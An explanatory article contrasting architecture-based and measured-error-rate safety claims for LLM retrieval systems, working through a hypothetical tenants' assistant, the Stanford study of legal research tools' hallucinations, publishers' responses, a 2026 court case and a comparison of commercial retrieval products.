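# Design Features and Measured Error Rates in Arguments That an LLM System Is Safe

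## Two ways to argue that a system is safe

Large language models (LLMs) learn from large collections of text and generate new text in reply to a question or instruction. Companies use them to build products that answer questions about law, medicine, banking and other subjects. The models also produce false statements, often in the same fluent prose as the true ones, so anyone who sells such a product for serious work has to argue that it is safe enough to use. Some sellers argue from the product's design, and others from a count of its errors. Publishers of legal databases, for example, argued from design when they promised answers free of fabrication on the grounds that their tools look documents up. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested that promise.

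A hypothetical assistant answers tenants' questions about a housing association's rules. Its maker could describe it by its features, saying that it answers from the association's handbook, looks up flats and staff in a knowledge graph, and passes every reply through a guardrail before the tenant sees it.

The maker could also describe the assistant by its record. Two housing officers who had no part in building it randomly sampled 500 questions that tenants asked in March and compared each reply with the handbook. The assistant declined to answer 50. Of its 450 answers, 18 (4%) contained at least one statement that the handbook contradicted or did not support.

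One way to argue that a system is safe or accurate is to point to a design feature it contains (an architecture claim). Another is to report its error rate, measured by a stated method on stated inputs (an evidence claim). Both claims may be true of the same product, but a buyer who has read only about the features cannot tell whether one reply in ten is wrong or one in ten thousand.

Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges*, draw much the same distinction. They want safety arguments to rest on evidence from evaluation rather than on "performative claims about augmented generation frameworks or graph-based techniques". They argue that the choice of technique does not matter "to some extent", provided that the evaluations show the system to be safe for the specific task in its setting. The qualifier is needed because an error rate measured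 in March applies only to March, and someone who wants to know whether it will hold after a new edition of the handbook has to know how the assistant works. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Safety Cases for AI Systems*, define a safety case as a documented, structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. Such an argument can draw on both kinds of claim.

### From a feature to a low error rate

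To get from "it has feature X" to "it rarely errs in use", the maker of the housing assistant needs four more statements to be true:

1. The feature works as specified.
2. It acts on the errors that matter.
3. It lowers the rate of those errors, and does not bring in as many new ones.
4. The reduction holds for real users and the questions they ask.

Each of these can hold while the next one fails. Even if the search component finds the right page of the handbook nearly every time, most of the harm to tenants may come from something else, such as replies that give a rule but leave out its exception. These omissions are also hard to count. Clegg and colleagues know of no way to check for them except comparing the output with the source material by hand.

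Even if the search component is relevant to the errors that hurt tenants, it may not reduce them. If it returns five pages when one would do, the four extra pages may distract the model. A reduction that the maker measured in its own tests may also disappear when tenants use the system. Staff who write test questions with the handbook open tend to use the handbook's words, while tenants describe problems in their own words, such as "the boiler is dead and it's Saturday."

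Even if the maker establishes all four statements, it has shown only that errors fell. A feature that halves a 40% error rate still leaves a rate of 20%. The argument also needs an absolute error rate. If that rate comes from real use, it can support the argument without the chain for as long as nothing important changes.

### How retrieval works, and where it fails

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a design that fetches documents relevant to a question and gives them to the model with the question. Without retrieval, the model answers from what it learned in training, which Magesh and colleagues call working "closed-book".

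Before any tenant asks a question, the system cuts the handbook into passages, and an embedding model turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that are close together. The system stores these vectors in an index. When a question comes in, the system turns it into a vector too, fetches the passages with the closest vectors, adds them to the prompt beside the question, and has the LLM write an answer. Some systems match keywords instead of vectors. Many add a reranker, a second model that reorders the fetched passages and passes on only the best.

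Sunil, V and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Knowledge Retrieval for Generation*, write the probability that such a system gives answer *y* to question *x* as

P(y | x) = Σ P(d | x) × P(y | x, d)

where the sum runs over the fetched documents *d*. P(d | x) is the probability that the retriever picks document *d* for this question, and P(y | x, d) is the probability that the model writes *y* with that document in front of it. The formula is an idealisation, since the pipeline that Sunil and colleagues describe pastes all the passages into one prompt. It does show where errors get in. The retriever can favour the wrong document, and the model can write the wrong answer from the right one. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the document is true.

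Retrieval can prevent the model from guessing without the relevant documents. Its training data probably never included this association's rules on subletting, and without them it may produce a rule that sounds like other landlords' rules.

Many errors remain possible. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) lists sixteen kinds, with a worked example of each. Some errors start when the system retrieves the wrong text. In one example, a passage explained why typhoons strike the Philippines but called it only "the country", so the retriever treated the passage as irrelevant to a question about the Philippines. In other examples, the system retrieves the right text but the model misreads it. When asked what sentences two defendants received, a model gave one defendant's sentence and then said that the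 other had 30 days to appeal it.

The model can also give answers that the documents do not support. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, which the files did not record, it replied that the company had raised nothing. In another example, the hospital records said that a patient had been generally healthy before the symptoms began, but the model answered that the patient had a history of Parkinson's disease.

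*A Systems-Level Analysis of Sensitivity, Robustness, and Stability in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) identifies another failure between search and answer, in which the passage containing the answer is left out of the final prompt. The paper warns against combining all these failures into one accuracy score, because a fault in the index and a fault in the model need different repairs. Separating them also helps a buyer see that a seller's figure for how often the search finds the right page measures only the search.

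Leung and colleagues leave faults in the documents themselves out of their list. A housing association can't leave them out, because if the handbook prints the wrong emergency number, even a flawless pipeline will deliver it.

### Knowledge graphs

A knowledge graph stores facts as entities and the relations between them, and a system can query it or retrieve from it. The association's graph might record that Flat 12 belongs to Elm House and that Elm House has a caretaker named Osei. When a tenant asks who looks after Flat 12, the system finds the flat in the graph, follows the two relations, and gives the model the caretaker's name. A document search might have to find two pages and rely on the model to combine them.

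The graph can therefore prevent some errors that arise when a model combines facts, such as attaching one building's caretaker to another building. It also leaves a path that a reviewer can inspect. Designers can add the facts to the prompt to inform the model's answer, or constrain the answer by rejecting statements that conflict with the graph.

All of this depends on the graph's contents. Clegg and colleagues point out that the graph must be comprehensive, current and correct, which is hard to guarantee where the facts keep changing, and that mistakes in it can carry through to the output. They add that in large private domains LLMs often extract the relations automatically. The graph meant to keep an LLM's output accurate may therefore contain errors made by an LLM.

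This approach can fail in ways similar to retrieval. The system can match the question to the wrong Elm House, or the model can misstate a fact that is correct in the graph. The graph also contains nothing useful for many questions. For example, whether lending a flat to a cousin for a month counts as subletting depends on how a clause is read, and a model that answers from the graph alone has no support for either answer.

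### Guardrails

A guardrail is a filter or rule outside the main model that checks the model's inputs, outputs or actions while the system runs. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) describes guardrails as working independently of the underlying model. In the housing assistant, one filter might check the tenant's message and block it or pass it on. If the message passes, the model drafts a reply and another filter checks the draft. The system then sends the draft, replaces it with a stock refusal, or refers the matter to a person.

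*Governance Architecture for Autonomous Agent Systems* (2026) describes two well-known examples. Llama Guard is a language model fine-tuned to classify inputs and outputs as safe or unsafe. NeMo Guardrails lets developers write rules for how a conversation may proceed, in a scripting language called Colang. Both work on the text that passes between user and model. Llama Guard does not decide whether the model may call a tool, such as one that issues refunds, and NeMo Guardrails does not isolate a system's actions.

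A guardrail can prevent only the errors it checks for. A filter for abuse and threats will pass a polite reply that gives the wrong notice period. To catch that error, a filter has to compare the draft with the handbook, and even then it may miss the error if the search retrieved last year's page, because the draft may match that page. The same filter might catch a misreading of the right page, or an answer the page doesn't support, if it interprets the page more accurately than the model does.

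A checker also makes two kinds of error. It can pass a bad output or stop a good one. Samani and Atkeson (2026), in *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, call the frequencies of these errors the false-acceptance rate and the false-rejection rate. Suppose that 40 of 1,000 drafts are wrong, and that a filter accepts a quarter of the wrong drafts and rejects 5% of the right ones. It stops 30 wrong drafts and lets 10 through. It also stops 48 right ones, so most of the drafts it blocks are right. A seller who reports only that the filter catches 75% of errors leaves out these wrongly rejected drafts.

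### What counts as an error

In a product that cites its sources, a hallucination is output that is false or that its cited source does not support. Magesh and colleagues use a similar definition and illustrate it with the question of whether the US Constitution protects a right to same-sex marriage. Answering "yes" and citing *Obergefell v. Hodges* is correct and well sourced. If the answer instead cites *Miranda v. Arizona*, a case about police questioning, it counts as a hallucination even though "yes" is true. They class a "yes" with no citation as incomplete.

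Many researchers use the word "hallucination" differently. *The Case for Repeatable, Open, and Expert-Grounded Hallucination Benchmarks* (2025) notes that the field has no agreed operational definition and offers one that relies on a human expert's judgment and includes incoherent and unverified statements. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) trace the word's history in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. In machine translation it meant output unrelated to the source text. In summarisation it came to cover anything the document did not support, true or not, and later it spread to factual error in general.

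Liu and colleagues give the example of a model that reads a passage saying that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation may call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while a researcher who tests general knowledge may mark it correct. Liu and colleagues want evaluators to state what they take as true, what the model could see, and which source takes priority when sources conflict.

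An answer is grounded if the documents supplied to the system support it, but a grounded answer is not necessarily true. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) observe in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that a wrong answer can carry a correct citation when the document itself is false. An answer can also be true but ungrounded. In an example from *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), a model is given a biography of Shakespeare that mentions only *Hamlet*, and answers that Shakespeare wrote *Romeo and Juliet*. The answer is correct but comes from the model's memory, so a reader cannot check it against the biography or distinguish it from a wrong answer given from memory.

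Wallat and colleagues also consider answers in which the citation supports the statement but the model never relied on it. For example, a model can answer from its training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then cite a page that happens to agree. The reader can't distinguish this citation from one the model relied on. Magesh and colleagues use "grounded" in a stricter, legal sense, in which the cited authority must govern the question. A faithful summary of a case from the wrong jurisdiction would fail their test, although it would pass the usual one in computer science.

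Abstention, or declining to answer, is the correct response when the documents do not contain the answer. *Teaching Nemotron Greek* (2026), which covers retrieval and question answering in modern Greek, measures how often the model declines questions that the text does not answer and how often it declines questions that the text does answer. Both measures are needed because a model could get a perfect score on the first by always declining, or on the second by never declining.

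### One set of replies, many rates

An error rate also needs a unit. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, define a claim as a minimal factual statement that a checker can verify independently. Their claim-level rate is the share of all claims that are hallucinated, and their answer-level rate is the share of answers with at least one such claim. Both rates count claims that the evidence doesn't support, even if it doesn't contradict them. Das and colleagues also give strict versions, which count only claims that the evidence contradicts.

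The housing officers' 500 questions show how much these can differ. The handbook contained answers to 472 of them but not to the other 28. The assistant correctly declined 20 of the 28 and wrongly declined 30 of the 472. Its 450 answers contained 2,700 claims. The officers faulted 27 of these claims, in 18 answers, and in 9 of those answers the handbook directly contradicted at least one claim.

| Measure | Count | Rate |
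|---|---|---|
| Claim-level error rate | 27 of 2,700 claims | 1.0% |
| Strict answer-level error rate | 9 of 450 answers | 2.0% |
| Answer-level error rate | 18 of 450 answers | 4.0% |
| Answerable questions wrongly declined | 30 of 472 questions | 6.4% |
| Confident errors among all wrong responses | 18 of 48 responses | 37.5% |
| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | 20 of 28 questions | 71.4% |

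A brochure could accurately print 1% or 4%. It could also print 37.5%, because *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, defines "hallucination rate" as the share of incorrect responses in which the model answered confidently when it could have refused. Unlike an ordinary error rate, this measure can rise when an assistant improves. If the housing assistant answered the 30 answerable questions it had declined, and got them all right, its hallucination rate would rise to 100%.

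The gap between claim-level and answer-level error rates grows with the number of claims in an answer. If each claim is wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, an answer with *n* claims contains at least one error with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n. At a claim-level rate of 1%, this is about 6% for six claims and 18% for twenty. The assistant averages six claims per answer, but its answer-level rate is 4% because its errors cluster in the same answers. The two rates may also count errors of different severity. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety document published with that model, counts minor and major errors in its claim-level rate but only major errors in its rate per response.

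### Inputs and comparisons

Samani and Atkeson's general rule is that an estimate of reliability is only as good as its reference and its inputs. The housing officers used the handbook as their reference, so their 4% measures whether answers were grounded in it. An answer that repeated the handbook's wrong emergency number would have passed.

Their inputs were questions from real tenants, so the 4% is a field measurement, meaning an error rate from real use rather than from a prepared test set. OpenAI makes a similar distinction in the GPT-5 document between offline evaluation, on a fixed set of messages, and online measurement, on live traffic. A prepared set can mislead because it may be easier than real use or much harder. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, reports safety scores on conversations that the company chose because earlier models handled them badly, and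 cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. Chance also affects the measured rate. With 18 faulty answers in 450, the 95% confidence interval for the assistant's answer-level rate is about 2.5% to 6.2%.

Whether an error rate is acceptable also depends on what it is compared with. A rate of 4% is an improvement if the association's telephone staff make a mistake in 8% of their answers, but it may not be if tenants used to consult a correct leaflet. Relative figures hide the actual rates, since a fall from 50% to 30% and a fall from 5% to 3% are both a 40% reduction in errors.

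Crediting a feature with a reduction requires an ablation, which tests the same system with and without that one feature. OpenAI did this when it tested GPT-5 with web browsing on and off. Comparing the housing assistant with a general chatbot is not an ablation, because the model, the instructions and the documents all differ, and any of them could account for the gap. Comparisons over time have the same weakness. OpenAI warns against comparing the scores in the Astra document with those in earlier system cards, because the policies, graders and datasets have changed.

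## Legal research tools sold as free of hallucinations

LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, the owner of Westlaw, have long dominated the American market for legal research databases. In 2023 both began to sell AI assistants that use those databases to answer questions. Lawyers had reason to be wary, because a New York lawyer faced sanctions that year for citing cases that ChatGPT had invented.

### What the publishers promised

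When LexisNexis launched its assistant, Lexis+ AI, in October 2023, it promised "hallucination-free linked legal citations" and answers grounded in its own collection of legal content. Casetext, which Thomson Reuters bought for $650 million, promised that its assistant CoCounsel "does not make up facts", saying that controls limited it to answering from reliable databases or not answering at all. Thomson Reuters said that Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research avoids hallucinations "by relying on the trusted content within Westlaw" and by adding checks. Magesh and colleagues, who collected these statements, found that none of the companies had given clear evidence for them. In a podcast interview in February 2024, Mike Dahn, the head of product management for Westlaw, said that retrieval "dramatically reduces hallucinations to nearly zero".

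All of these are claims about architecture that rest on retrieval from trusted content. LexisNexis has published the most detail about how its system works. Wellen (2024), in *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Trustworthy Linked Legal Citations*, describes five checkpoints that every question passes through. The first four improve the search by matching both words and meaning, favouring recent results, ranking results with signals from Shepard's (the company's service for checking how later courts have treated a case), and favouring important cases and courts. The fifth catches invented cases by confirming that the cited cases are real. None of the checkpoints, as Wellen describes them, compares a sentence in the answer with the case cited for it.

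The LexisNexis promise is also narrower than it first appears. Jeff Pfeifer, the company's chief product officer, told Legal Dive that "linked" means the user can open the reference through a hyperlink. A tool can satisfy that promise and still misstate every case it links to. Magesh and colleagues point out that a tool linking to *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would count as hallucination-free. They also mention a report that in 2024 Lexis+ AI cited cases "decided in 2025", so even the narrow promise may have been false.

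LexisNexis has since softened its wording. An earlier version of the same post, Wellen's *How Lexis+ AI Delivers Hallucination-Free Linked Legal Citations*, offered "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", although it conceded that "our promise is not perfection". The later version calls the citations "verified and reliable". By August 2025, LexisNexis (2025) was telling customers to trust only linked citations and to check each one before using it. The Thomson Reuters promises were also hard to pin down, because one executive seemed to use "hallucination" only for invented cases and statutes, while another used it for any answer that sounds plausible but is completely false.

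### How Magesh and colleagues tested the tools

Magesh and colleagues wrote or collected 202 legal questions and registered them on 22 March 2024, before they ran the test. Registration prevented them from choosing questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. The questions fell into four categories:

- 80 questions of general legal research, such as bar exam problems and requests to explain a doctrine
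- 70 questions whose answer depends on the place or the date, for example because federal appeals courts disagree or a recent ruling changed the law
- 22 questions with a false premise, such as a request for a case holding that a pedestrian can steal sunlight from solar panels
- 30 questions about simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion

The researchers pasted each question into a new conversation with Lexis+ AI and with Ask Practical Law AI, a Thomson Reuters tool that searches guides written by its lawyers. They also put the questions to GPT-4, a general model with no database to search. These runs ended on 22 April. They tested Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research from 23 to 27 May, after Thomson Reuters gave them access.

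Three people graded the responses by hand. They graded a response as hallucinated if it was false or wrongly sourced, as incomplete if it was a refusal, was irrelevant or cited no source, and as accurate otherwise. A fourth grader, who had not seen the original grades, graded a random sample of 48 responses and agreed with the original grade on 85.4% of them. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.77, where 1 is perfect agreement.

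| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 131 (65%) | 37 (18%) | 34 (17%) | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 85 (42%) | 51 (25%) | 66 (33%) | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 40 (20%) | 128 (63%) | 34 (17%) | 46% |
| GPT-4 | 98 (49%) | 17 (8%) | 87 (43%) | 47% |

With 202 questions, the 95% confidence interval for the hallucination rate is about 12% to 23% for Lexis+ AI and about 27% to 39% for Westlaw. Chance can't explain the gap between either tool's rate and a rate near zero.

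Ask Practical Law AI and Lexis+ AI both hallucinated on 17% of questions, but they were not equally reliable. Ask Practical Law AI's rate was low mainly because it rarely gave a complete answer. When it did, the answer was hallucinated nearly half the time (last column), about the same share as for GPT-4.

Graders marked a response incorrect if it contained any false statement, whether or not the statement mattered to the question. In the ten questions that asked for a formatted case citation, a missing court or a year that was off by one also counted as an error. Without these ten questions, Westlaw's rate is still 32% and Lexis+ AI's is still 17%. Magesh and colleagues also reworded 15 questions after registering them, but leaving those out lowers the legal tools' rates by only one or two percentage points.

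Part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate comes from the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words, against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI made errors at a constant rate per word, a rough calculation suggests that stretching its complete answers from 219 to 350 words would raise the share with a hallucination from 21% to about 31%. Westlaw's share was 44%, so length probably accounts for less than half of the gap. Counting errors claim by claim, as Das and colleagues do in their 2026 study of legal retrieval systems, would test this directly.

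### Where retrieval helped and where it did not

The totals hide large differences between kinds of question. These are the numbers of hallucinated responses in each category:

| Category | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General research (80) | 16 | 27 | 11 | 34 |
| Place or date (70) | 13 | 29 | 18 | 34 |
| False premise (22) | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Simple facts (30) | 1 | 5 | 4 | 17 |

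GPT-4 did worst on questions it had to guess at because it had no documents to consult. When asked who wrote the majority opinion in ten randomly chosen cases, it hallucinated nine times. Lexis+ AI and Westlaw did not hallucinate on any of the ten, mostly because they failed to answer. Lexis+ AI gave seven incomplete responses and Westlaw gave nine.

Retrieval made a bigger difference on questions about splits between the federal appeals courts. GPT-4 hallucinated on 12 of the 19 questions, Westlaw on 6 and Lexis+ AI on 3. The two legal tools gave incomplete answers to only a few.

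The ranking changed on the 20 questions about well-established rules, such as the four factors of fair use in copyright. Westlaw hallucinated on nine, GPT-4 on one and Lexis+ AI on none. A model may well have learned such rules in training, in which case a search adds little and can bring in passages that the model misinterprets. Twenty questions are too few to establish a rate, but the result is a reason not to assume that a system with retrieval will beat one without it on every kind of question.

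GPT-4 hallucinated more than any of the legal tools over all 202 questions, and Magesh and colleagues conclude that legal retrieval can reduce hallucinations. However, they did not test the same system with and without retrieval, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference retrieval caused. They also instructed GPT-4 to cite case law and not to hedge "unless absolutely necessary", which discouraged it from declining to answer and probably led to fewer incomplete responses and more hallucinated ones.

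The underlying models may also differ. Westlaw's tool appears to run on GPT-4, but Thomson Reuters has published little about how the tool uses it. At launch, LexisNexis named several models, including GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2, and described a custom model trained for legal work. Only LexisNexis could test Lexis+ AI without its search, because outsiders cannot switch the search off.

### How a real citation can support a false statement

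The legal tools list the documents they retrieved, but not the exact passages the model received. Magesh and colleagues compared these documents with the answers to infer what had probably gone wrong in each hallucinated response. Many responses had more than one cause, so the shares below add up to more than 100% for some tools.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
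| The search missed the most relevant sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
| The model reasoned badly or misread the source | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model agreed with a user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Searches often failed because legal terms can look alike but mean different things. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal trials, Lexis+ AI relied on a source about "moral turpitude", an unrelated term. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it returned a real case, *Luther v. Locke*. The case probably looked like a close match because it contains the name "Luther" and many uses of the word "judge".

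Even when a tool cites a relevant case, the rule it states may no longer be the law. Lexis+ AI described a rule about searching cars from *Arturo D.* and cited *People v. Lopez* in support, but *Lopez* overturned *Arturo D.* A lawyer who clicked the link would find a real case that discusses the same rule, and would have to read far enough to learn that the court had abandoned it.

Westlaw more often found useful documents and then misread them. In one answer, its tool wrote that a court had recognised players' property rights in the online game Second Life. The cited passage only described an announcement by the defendant, the company that ran the game. In another, the tool cited the Supreme Court's decision in *Robers v. United States* for the opposite of what the Court had held. The tool also produced a paragraph of the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist.

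Better search might prevent up to half of the hallucinations that Magesh and colleagues found in Lexis+ AI, but it would leave most of Westlaw's in place. Both companies advertised retrieval from trusted content, but a buyer can't tell from that description whether a product's hallucinations come mainly from poor search.

One safeguard may have made errors harder to find. Westlaw's KeyCite service puts a red flag on cases that are no longer good law on at least one point. Magesh and colleagues repeatedly saw the assistant state a rule from an overturned case without citing the case. They suspect that the system adds citations after writing the text and leaves out the flagged ones. If so, the reader sees the false statement without the citation that would have exposed it.

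These errors can take longer to catch than an invented case, which a lawyer can discover by searching for it and finding nothing. *The Weekly Inference*, a post about CoCounsel by the law firm Steptoe, warns that a link shows only that a source exists. The lawyer still has to check whether the source supports the sentence and remains good law.

### The publishers' replies

Thomson Reuters first objected that the researchers had tested the wrong product. The May 2024 version of the study covered Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research. The company told Artificial Lawyer, in *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), that Ask Practical Law AI was not meant for research into primary law (statutes, regulations and court decisions). LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) reported that Dahn's "nearly zero" had referred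 to the Westlaw tool.

Both points were fair, and the tool's narrow library probably explains its many incomplete responses. But Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to the Westlaw tool three times, and agreed only after the study came out. LawNext's *In Redo of Its Study, Stanford Finds Westlaw’s AI Hallucinates* (2024) reported that, in the new test, the Westlaw tool hallucinated at nearly twice the rate of Lexis+ AI.

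Dahn then responded in a June 2024 post for Thomson Reuters, giving the accuracy of AI-Assisted Research as "approximately 90% based on how our customers use it". The company had tested the tool on hundreds of real research questions. Two lawyers graded each result, and a senior lawyer settled disagreements. Dahn suggested that the study had found more errors because it included types of questions that customers rarely or never ask.

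This is an evidence claim, and the grading procedure sounds careful. The post also reports that about one answer in ten was inaccurate, which fits "nearly zero" hallucinations only if a hallucination means an invented case. Outsiders cannot repeat the test because the post omits the questions, their exact number, the rule for marking an answer accurate and how incomplete answers were treated. Magesh and colleagues warn that US law can make companies liable for advertising claims they cannot substantiate.

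The published results allow a partial check of Dahn's explanation. The strangest questions in the study are those about simple facts and those with false premises, and leaving them out raises Westlaw's hallucination rate from 33% to 37%. The other 150 questions belong to nine smaller groups, such as bar exam problems, local court rules and recent changes in the law. Westlaw's rate in these groups ranged from 25% to 55%, so no mixture of them can produce a rate below 25%.

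If the 90% figure is right, customers' questions must be easier than the study's questions of the same kind, or the company's graders must have accepted answers that Magesh and colleagues rejected. A different mix of topics does not seem enough to explain the gap, although the rates for each group are rough because the groups contain only 10 to 30 questions each.

Dahn also argued that customers knew about the errors. The tool's homepage carried a notice that it could "occasionally produce inaccuracies" and that lawyers should use it alongside other research. In his experience, customers could usually spot a wrong answer quickly with the references and KeyCite. Magesh and colleagues accept that the tools can be a useful first step in research but doubt that they save time, because a lawyer who cannot predict which answers are wrong has to check every statement. The *Arturo D.* error shows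 why checking can be slow. Neither side measured how long lawyers take to find such errors or how many they miss, and a firm would need both figures to know whether the warning works.

LexisNexis replied that its own analysis suggested "a much lower rate of hallucination", according to Legal Dive, but it did not give a rate there that readers could compare with the 17%. LexisNexis' post *Stanford Study Finds Lexis+ AI Provides Accurate Responses* advertised the study's finding that Lexis+ AI gave accurate answers more than three times as often as a competitor, Ask Practical Law AI. The same post announced a second generation of Lexis+ AI with improved retrieval that "addresses many of the service issues noted in the study".

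Magesh and colleagues agree that their results do not apply to the newer version, and they noticed the answers from Lexis+ AI changing during their tests. The improvement may have been real, but until someone measures the new version's errors, citing its better retrieval is only another claim about architecture. Repeating the test with the published questions would not be enough, because the developers could have fixed those particular answers, so Magesh and colleagues held back a random half of their dataset.

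The unusual questions do limit what the study can show. Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions because lawyers most need to research those. They do not present 17% or 33% as the error rate in everyday use, and only the publishers know what their customers ask. A promise of no hallucinations is easier to test, because a few dozen confirmed hallucinations are enough to refute it, even if the questions that produced them were unusually hard.

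### What followed the 2024 tests

Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI products, published a comparison of legal tools with human lawyers in February 2025. It covered tasks such as summarising documents and answering questions about them, but not legal research. Thomson Reuters took part with CoCounsel, while LexisNexis withdrew Lexis+ AI before publication. Vals covered legal research in a second report in October 2025, which compared three smaller products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, with ChatGPT and with lawyers. ChatGPT was about as accurate as the specialised products but worse at citing suitable authorities.

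Neither Thomson Reuters nor LexisNexis took part in the October test, so it contains no newer figure for the tools that Magesh and colleagues examined. Companies that expect a poor score can stay out of a voluntary comparison, so the remaining scores may make the industry look better than it is.

No independent error rate for legal research with CoCounsel or with Protégé, LexisNexis's newer assistant, seems to have appeared in 2026. The publishers have continued to argue from design. LexisNexis lists four ways Lexis+ AI reduces the risk of hallucination, and all four are features, such as links to primary sources and retrieval from its own content. Thomson Reuters' *When AI Hallucinations Hit the Courtroom* recommends systems that use retrieval "to ensure that answers are only coming from validated materials", although the Westlaw tool that misread *Robers* was also working from a validated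 database.

In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, described errors of the same kind in work drafted with CoCounsel. *United States v. Farris* (2026) deals with two briefs that Steven Howe, a court-appointed lawyer, filed for a man appealing his sentence. One of Howe's staff uploaded lower-court documents to CoCounsel to produce a first draft, which Howe then worked on for six hours. He repeated the process for the reply brief.

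The judges first became suspicious because the main brief's file name was "CoCounsel Skill Results". They then found three quotations that did not appear in the sources cited for them, although the sources were real. The brief also claimed that the court had reversed a longer sentence in *United States v. Washington*, when the court had upheld it. It cited *United States v. Anthony* as a case with no evidence that the defendant had supervised anyone, although that defendant had conceded doing so.

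Howe admitted that AI had produced the false quotations and that he had not checked the draft properly. The court refused to pay him for the appeal, replaced him and referred the matter for possible discipline. It held that citing real cases did not excuse him. It also warned lawyers that tools from trusted legal publishers can be inaccurate, and cited the study by Magesh and colleagues as evidence.

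The case is strong evidence that this kind of failure still occurred after the 2024 tests. According to Howe, a product that Casetext had once advertised as not making up facts made up three quotations. The opinion does not explain whether or how CoCounsel searched for cases while drafting. Writing a brief from uploaded documents is also a different task from answering a research question, so *Farris* is not a repeat of the 2024 test on a newer product.

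The case also cannot give an error rate, because the court did not know how many briefs lawyers had drafted with CoCounsel or how many of them contained such errors. Lawyers who check their drafts remove false quotations before any judge can see them, and some of the false quotations that remain go unnoticed. These judges had an unusual clue in the file name. Their opinion is consistent with CoCounsel inventing quotations in one brief out of five or in one out of five thousand. To estimate the rate, someone would have to take a random sample of CoCounsel's drafts before lawyers edited them and check every quotation and holding against its source.

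## Retrieval products that share a design and differ in errors

Only the publishers could have tested their legal tools with the search switched off. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, August 2026) reports nearly that comparison on other products. The study tested three commercial retrieval products, and GPT-5.4 without any documents, on 1,000 short factual questions, and repeated the whole test three times. GPT-5.4 answered about 56% of the questions wrongly, compared with 2–3% for the retrieval products, which is strong evidence for retrieval.

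All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the three products tested. The other two products came from OpenAI and Google. Three LLM judges from different model families graded the answers without knowing which product had written them, and all three agreed 98.9% of the time. The company published its logs so that others can recompute the results. Its product came last on accuracy and on the study's main score, so the test was not obviously tilted in its favour.

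Comparing OpenAI's product with GPT-5.4 alone is close to an ablation. Both used the same model with its reasoning turned off, but they differed in the search and the instructions. Accuracy was 28.6% for GPT-5.4 alone and 94.8% for the product.

Two features of the test made retrieval look more effective. The questions are derived from a benchmark whose makers chose questions that models often get wrong, which raised the error rate without documents. The researchers also built the document collection around the questions, with one web page for each. The collection contained answers to 982 of the 1,000 questions, and few companies can expect their files to cover 98% of what customers ask.

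### When the documents lack the answer

For the other 18 questions, the page the researchers had collected turned out not to state the fact. They kept these questions to see whether the products would decline to answer. They asked each product every question three times, which gave 54 such trials per product.

| System | Correct | Declined | Correct when it answered | Answered when the documents lacked the answer |
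|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-5.4) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% | 12 of 54 (22.2%) |
| Google (Gemini 3 Flash) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% | 53 of 54 (98.1%) |
| CustomGPT.ai (Claude Sonnet 4.6) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% | 9 of 54 (16.7%) |
| GPT-5.4 without documents | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | – |

A buyer who looked only at accuracy would choose Google's product, which almost never declined.

Many of the unsupported answers were true, because the models had learned the facts in training. Google's product was right in 33 of its 53 answers, OpenAI's in 6 of 12 and CustomGPT.ai's in 6 of 9. Google's product was therefore wrong in 20 of these trials (37%), compared with about 2.4% on the questions that the documents covered.

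The overall error rate depends on the share of questions that the documents can answer. If a customer's documents lacked the answer to a fifth of the questions, and these rates stayed the same, Google's product would give wrong answers to about 9% of all questions and CustomGPT.ai's to about 3%. The gap could be wider with private documents, as Do Rosario and colleagues expect but did not test, because a model is unlikely to have learned a company's contracts in training.

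The sample of eighteen questions is small, and asking each one three times adds little information. The study's 95% confidence intervals for CustomGPT.ai (9% to 29%) and OpenAI (13% to 35%) overlap too much to rank the two. Google's interval, 90% to nearly 100%, is far above both.

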